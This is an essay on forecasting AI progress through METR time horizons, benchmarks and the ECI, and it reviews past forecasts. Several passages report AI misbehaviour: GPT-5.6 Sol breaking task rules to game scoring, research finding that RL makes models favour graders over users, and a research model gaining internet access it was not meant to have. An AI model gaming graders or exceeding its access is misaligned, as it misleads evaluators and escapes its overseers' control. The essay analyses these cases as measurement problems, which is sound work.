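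These intervals make comparisons over short periods almost useless. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon may not have grown at all or may have grown more than tenfold, which is why Lee doubted whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The trend over three years is still fairly clear, even with a very uncertain last point. The horizon had doubled every 5.6 months since GPT-4 if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, and every 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. Both rates are faster than the original doubling time of seven months.

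The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the best models have outgrown METR's tasks only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough at 80% or 95%. This is a reasonable point. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Naam puts at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well within the range METR can measure. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so a forecaster could follow the 80% figure for a while longer.

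Measuring models against much higher success rates would require better tests. If faults make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 99%. METR would also need many more tasks, most of them very short, to distinguish a 99% success rate from 97%.

### One model, three time horizons

A measurement with too few long tasks is imprecise. METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it broke the rules.

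| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a sound measurement.

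Every way of scoring attempts that break the rules can give the wrong success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks. It solves three properly, fails three and breaks the rules on four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% if the tester leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. The true rate depends on how many of the four the agent could have solved properly, which nobody observed. A tester who leaves them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the other six. That assumption is too generous if the agent breaks the rules mainly when it is stuck.

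If runs in which the model breaks the rules count as successes, the score misleads anyone who wants to know what the model can do for a user. Counting them as failures suits a user who needs work done as instructed, but it can hide growing ability. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model breaks the rules, so the size of the problem probably also varies between tests.

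METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to assess the model's risks, but a forecaster can't cite the judgement as evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### Why reinforcement learning can weaken the tests

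GPT-5.6 Sol could be an unusual model, but there are reasons to expect more cases like it, since RL can encourage reward hacking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether RL makes a model more inclined to satisfy its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often.

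A benchmark puts a model in a similar position, with a program or another model as the grader. If RL makes a model better at producing answers that graders accept, its scores can rise faster than its usefulness. The experiment covered a single run, and the researchers created the conflict on purpose. In a well-made test, a model can only satisfy the grader by doing the task, so the result doesn't justify dismissing benchmark gains in general. It does mean that flaws in a test matter more as RL continues, and a test that was good enough for 2024 models may no longer be adequate in 2027.

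In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

If 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in at most 100 rounds. With 100 environments, the maximum falls to 10. A habit of working out what the scorer rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. Variety therefore reduces how often narrow tricks are reinforced, but doesn't do the same for the general habit. Useful general skills, such as planning and checking one's work, also benefit because they apply across environments.

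This is a problem for developers because they need a wide variety of tasks for RL to keep producing gains. Training on those tasks could both improve a model and make its scores harder to trust, so a rising score would not show how much the model had improved.

### From test scores to real work

Benchmarks also become less reliable for more ordinary reasons. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software repairs, was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The leaked problems make scores too high, while the faulty tests make them too low and keep even an excellent model from reaching 100%. Near the top of such a benchmark, a two-point gain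 may come from better programming or from memorized answers.

Even a sound automatic test covers only part of a job. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the time horizon is close to meaningless for this sort of reason. METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. Witkin also thinks the group of people who provided the human times was too small and unrepresentative.

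These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as 16 hours of a programmer's ordinary work, but weaker reasons to reject the trend, since every model faces the same artificial conditions. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. Evidence that performance on real work grows much more slowly would undermine the trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on this. It gives success rates on real research tasks inside the company, grouped by task length. The last two rows below give rough estimates of the time horizon on real work. They come from fitting the type of curve METR uses through the two groups, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

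| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Success rates improved much more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so the October curve is flatter than the March curve, and the models are useful but unreliable over a wide range of task lengths.

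The 80% figures extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table, so they could easily be wrong. But Naam's own estimate for OpenAI, adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, is also about 16 minutes, and the comparable figure for Google is about nine minutes. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% is therefore compatible with fast growth at 50%. As researchers come to trust the models, they may also give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

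Naam calculates that horizons predicted from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR timed newcomers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

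### Which errors affect the pace

The size of a measurement error matters less than whether it changes from one generation of models to the next when forecasting the pace of progress. If benchmarks always made models look four times as capable as they are, the growth rate would still be right, but the errors below can distort it.

| Source of error | Measured pace |
|---|---|
| Developers train more on tasks like those in the test | Too fast |
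| Models exploit the scoring more often and testers miss it | Too fast |
| Testers fail more runs for breaking rules, including on tasks the model could have done properly | Too slow |
| Models approach the top of a benchmark | Too slow |
| Newer models could make good use of more tokens than testers allow | Too slow |
| Companies hold back their best models for longer | Too slow |

We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The token limit alone can cause a large error, as AISI's security tests showed. The errors that make progress look too fast are harder to measure from outside, because only the developer knows what was in the training data, and a tester can't count exploits that nobody noticed. Comparing tests with different weaknesses helps, because a rise that appears on private tasks, on new tasks and in real work is unlikely to come from leaked answers or faulty scoring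 alone.

### Harder tasks and other kinds of test

METR has since added harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, says the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast but had become harder to measure.

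The models did much worse where the work depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports the view that gains are smaller in work that is hard to check, but if no design is useful, the result can't show whether the models are improving. Grading the designs on a finer scale than "useful" or "not useful" would reveal progress earlier.

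Longer tasks also take longer to prepare. Each measurement of how long an expert needs for a month-long task requires a month of paid work, and by the time METR has enough such tasks, a new generation of models may be able to do most of them. METR has therefore begun trying measures that don't depend on ever longer tasks. Its NanoGPT study, for example, measured the size of an improvement instead of scoring pass or fail.

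In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

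The two models came out only four months apart. Still, this was a pilot with one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. The 1.8 also counts only human working time, so it leaves out any wait for experiments. But the design avoids two of the time horizon's main problems. METR doesn't have to find tasks that the newest model fails, and a person working alongside the model may notice when it improves the score without improving the program.

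## How forecasts made months ahead have fared, and how to make one now

AI progress has already exceeded many of the forecasts that people made in 2024 and 2025 for the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts in October and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly.

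### The record

Several of these forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Others come from Ajeya Cotra, who publishes yearly predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of very fast progress. Revenue in the table is annualised (one month's revenue multiplied by 12).

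| Question | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters, 2025–26 | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
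| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters, 2025–26 | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Much too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra, December 2024 | $17 billion in December 2025 | $30.5 billion | Too slow |
| Scores on five benchmarks | Cotra, December 2024 | Various, for the end of 2025 | Nearly all lower, except FrontierMath | Too fast |
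| Best ECI score | Cotra, January 2026 | 169 at the end of 2026 | 173.4 in November 2026 | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview | Todd, spring 2026 | About 6 hours | About 4 hours | Too fast |
| Overall pace of events | *AI 2027*, 2025 | A dated scenario | 70–90% of the forecast pace | Slightly too fast |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In the December 2024 survey, half of the researchers expected AI not to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a prize of $1 million each, until about 2054 or later. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled another in November. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Cotra was fairly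 confident that at the end of 2026 AI wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal would publish. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast such progress, and Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

The forecasts that were too fast missed by less than those that were too slow, though the difference was not always large. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18, or up to three times as long as they said. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was too slow by a similar factor. He expected AI to take 16 months to reach 32%, and it took less than five.

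*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 80%, something expected after 24 months arrives after 30. But the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was already about $65 billion. *AI 2027* also presented its scenario as the single most likely course of events, not as a median forecast, which AI would be equally likely to beat or miss.

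Some of the boldest forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% under its own, more precise definition. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

### Were the questions fair?

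Todd reviewed the forecasts before their deadline, which makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. A reviewer who sees a score of 94% in October already knows that a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was too low, but has to wait until the end of December to know whether a forecast of 99% was too high. An early review therefore finds most of the forecasts that were too low and hardly any that were too high.

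This can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a good reason to give extra weight to forecasts whose end date has passed. Cotra's predictions for 2025, made in December 2024, are among these, and on benchmarks they erred in the opposite direction. She overestimated progress on nearly every test and badly underestimated revenue. The revenue miss may be smaller than it looks, because she forecast a multiple of the figure the survey's organisers gave for the end of 2024, about $4.5 billion. A friend of hers found that the true figure was probably closer to $6.4 billion.

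The questions also overlap. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test work that a program can score, which is where developers have applied the most RL. A forecaster who underestimated RL on such tasks would have been wrong on all three, but that is closer to one mistake than three. Forecasts about the wider economy have done better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

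The record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Todd's title. Since 2025, people have underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, and how much customers would pay for it. The record doesn't show that people underestimate AI in general, and someone who now doubles every forecast to make up for past errors could easily overestimate how fast AI will advance.

### One new model can change a forecast

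In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she replaced this with a guess of over 100 hours. The main new evidence was Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon of about 12 hours.

Some arithmetic shows how one model could do this. The best horizon in late November 2025 was 4.8 hours. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026, so Cotra's forecast of 24 hours already allowed for some acceleration. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the same doubling time gives 35 hours. If the doubling time is also halved to three and a half months, the forecast becomes 102 hours.

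The 12-hour measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end with the slow doubling time gives 15 hours at the end of the year, and starting from the high end with the fast one gives 560. Cotra knew this and also relied on other evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), each of which would have taken people weeks or months.

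We may never know whether 24 or 100 was closer, because METR doesn't have enough long tasks to measure such horizons. The horizon could also rise sharply without a matching improvement in any single agent. A month-long project is easier to divide among several workers than a one-hour repair, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by sharing the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

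Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast changed partly because of new models and partly because the group had switched to METR's new set of tasks, which gave different measurements for the same models.

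In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both better than he had expected, which he put down mostly to normal variation. He raised his expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 still beat them. If a forecaster's expectations are sound, one model beating them shouldn't make the next more likely to do so. Several such surprises in a row suggest that the forecaster is assuming too slow a pace.

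### Why scores jump

Even when ability rises steadily, a benchmark score can go from near zero to near the maximum in a few months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* shows an S-curve for each benchmark, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability adds a lot to the score. If the best model scores 5% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, a little steeper than in the earlier example, the best score a year later depends heavily on how fast the best models improve on the index.

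| ECI points gained in a year | Benchmark score now | Benchmark score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | 5% | 51% |
| 14 | 5% | 78% |

In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which roughly matches the middle row. In that case, an error of 4 points a year on the index means an error of 27 percentage points on the benchmark.

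Todd also found that he had misread small scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as if it were like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-curve shows why. If $p$ is the score, the quantity that rises in a straight line with ability is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds of a score rise by 0.71 between 2% and 4%, by 0.81 between 10% and 20%, and by only 0.20 between 10% and 12%. A forecaster should therefore take a rise from 2% to 4% about as seriously as one from 10% to 20%.

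Such jumps can also come just after a forecast is made. About a week after Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced o3, and the best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to 24%. Mantell and Stewart report that in 2026 the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Rapid gains on a benchmark end when scores near the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither test will be of much use for measuring progress in 2027.

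### What forecasters can't see and what they all get wrong

The newest models are often not public. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 included a model known as Model 4. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model Anthropic released in November is a variant of the earlier Model 3, and that METR had tested a version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz thinks Models 3 and 4 are fairly close in ability. Still, a six-month forecast made from public scores in November started from a model that was already behind unreleased ones.

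Even AI's current effect on the pace of research is hard to estimate. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, while the company's own survey suggested 4 times. Because research also needs chips, Todd took 1.6 to mean that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast. Raising 1.6 to the power of 0.55, the exponent Greenblatt has suggested for research labour, gives 1.3. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled suggests that Greenblatt's estimate was too low, unless causes other than AI explain most of the early speed-up.

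Averaging many forecasts helps less than one might hope, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ people each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two of their errors have a correlation of $r$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by only 1 point. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and adding another thousand forecasters hardly changes this. Forecasters of AI read the same papers and use the same trend lines, so when a trend breaks, most of them are wrong in the same direction.

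People who extrapolate trends successfully predicted the rise of AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also describes a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters.

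AI systems have not yet clearly overtaken human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

It isn't clear that AI systems would do any better at forecasting AI. Matching superforecasters on general questions is only weak evidence that they would, since superforecasters did worse than AI experts on this subject. Using more AI systems doesn't solve the problem either, as Wilson found that a team of all 274 did much worse against the professionals than the team of ten.

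### Testing a simple method on 2025

The ECI rises more evenly than single benchmarks, so it is a better starting point for a forecast. The simplest method is to add the recent yearly gain to the best current score. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7. At 6 points a year, the pace of models before o1, the best score a year later would have been 148.7. At 14 points a year, it would have been 156.7. GPT-5.2 Pro actually set the best score at 155.1, so the slower pace gave a forecast 6.4 points too low and the faster pace gave one 1.6 points too high.

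This test makes the faster pace look more accurate than it should, because Epoch AI calculated the pace of 14 points a year afterwards, from data that include the outcome. In December 2024, a forecaster had only the scores for o1-mini from September (136.6) and o1. Those two scores imply a pace of 23 points a year and a forecast of 165.6, which would have been ten points too high. The average of 23 and 6 is 14.5, close to the right pace, but nobody could have known then to use the average.

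Starting from a record score also adds error, because a model that sets a record is often a little above the trend; o1 was 1.6 points above it. If the forecast had started from Epoch AI's fitted line instead of o1's score, adding 14 points a year would have given almost exactly the right answer.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a fairer test because she made it in advance. The best score then was 154 and the recent pace was 15.5 points a year, so her forecast of 169 for the end of 2026 extended the trend, which took no special insight into AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 in November, so the forecast was too low by at least 4.4 points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Most of the misses in the table are much larger.

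Converting the index into a score on a single test was less successful. Cotra calculated that an ECI score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, then lowered this to 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a test. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September, before any public model had reached 169 on the index. Models had improved faster in mathematics than in general, and a forecast based on a single index can't account for that difference.

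### A forecast for 2027

The table applies the same method to Claude Fable 5.2's score at three paces: 14 points a year, half that, and 1.9 times that. The last figure uses the speedup METR found in Anthropic's own progress. The table also shows the results when starting from Epoch AI's fitted line, which was at about 168 in mid-November.

| Pace | Points per year | May 2027, from the latest score | November 2027, from the latest score | May 2027, from the line | November 2027, from the line |
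|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the recent pace | 7 | 177 | 180 | 172 | 175 |
| Recent pace | 14 | 180 | 187 | 175 | 182 |
| 1.9 times the recent pace | 26.6 | 187 | 200 | 182 | 195 |

The choice of starting point changes the May 2027 forecast by 5 points, while halving the pace changes it by 3.5. If Claude Fable 5.2 was an unusually strong model, the best score might not rise for a while. The trend line would take more than four months to reach 173.4 at 14 points a year, and almost nine months at 7 points a year. A few months without a new record would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown.

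Forecasters who agree with Ord that extra computing power will drive progress about half as strongly from 2027 would choose the half-pace figures, while those who expect new methods to replace RL as its returns fade would choose 14 points a year. The fastest figures assume that the speed-up at Anthropic spreads to whichever company leads. METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Starting from the latest score, that would give 183 in May and 193 in November.

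Each of these paces is constant, so none involves compounding in the strict sense. If the pace started at 26.6 points a year and doubled over the following year, the best score in November 2027 would be about 212. A score that high would be hard to explain without a strong feedback loop, although forecasters would first have to rule out a sudden increase in computing power.

People who think the gains are confined to checkable tasks could accept any of these figures, since the index consists of benchmarks. They would expect less improvement in work such as the tasks Hong took from Epoch AI's staff, which range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. No model had met the standard for an employee by November 2026. A forecast of the ECI is therefore more useful when paired with a second forecast, such as the chance that a model will meet that standard within a year.

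In May 2027, it will probably be too early to tell whether progress has kept a steady pace or slowed to half of it. The forecasts for those two paces will be only 3.5 points apart, while Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model at the end of December 2026 already runs from 166 to 176, and the uncertainty grows with time. By November 2027 the gap will be 7 points, which could be detectable from the scores of several models together. A pace 1.9 times as fast should be detectable sooner, since it would put the best score about 6 points above the steady forecast by May.

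A sensible compromise is to start at about 171, halfway between the latest score and the line, and assume the recent pace continues. This gives 178 in May and 185 in November. If the pace halves, the November figure falls to about 178, and if it nearly doubles, the figure rises to 197. The chance of a break in the trend within a year is roughly one in four, so both scenarios are worth taking seriously, but 185 is still the best single guess.

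Two details could spoil such a forecast. First, Epoch AI recalculates old scores when new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154 when Cotra wrote in January but 153.1 by September, so a forecaster should specify which version of the index will decide the question. Second, Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to place a model at 185, since the best models already get nearly full marks on some current ones.

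### What companies can do and what they release

Public scores depend partly on which models companies decide to release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A forecast of OpenAI's October score based only on its technical progress would have been wrong, though only for about a month.

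Pauses in training have been short so far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one from 20 September to 1 October, which the company ordered after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At 14 points a year on the ECI, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, far too little to notice. The loss could be larger if the pause broke up a long run of experiments, or smaller if the staff used the time for other useful work.

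Longer delays would have a larger effect. Suppose a company's best models improve by $r$ points a year, and the delay before release grows by $g$ years every year. Its public models then improve by

$$r(1-g)$$

points a year. If the delay grows from three months to six over one year, $g$ is 0.25 and a pace of 14 points falls to 10.5 in public. An outsider could easily mistake this for the slowdown that Ord expects. If the company later cut the delay back to three months, its public scores would rise unusually fast for a while without any change in its research.

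Dario Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) could slow AI research. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company normally takes six months to develop each such model, the wait could stretch this to eight or nine months, reducing progress to 67–75% of its former pace. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The proposal would matter most if AI-assisted research is now the main reason for faster progress. Amodei is asking for a law that doesn't yet exist.

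Companies also increasingly release models in stages or only to selected users. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer systems against attack, with wider access to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The model topped a public ranking before most people could use it. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so the general public can't use all of the model's abilities in biology and computer security.

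A forecast for 2027 therefore needs to state whose access counts. In November 2027, someone could check a forecast of the best ECI score of any model that Epoch AI has tested, but not a forecast about the best AI in existence, because outsiders may not learn about that model until months later. A forecast of which tools will be on sale should allow for a further delay, especially in fields where companies fear misuse.
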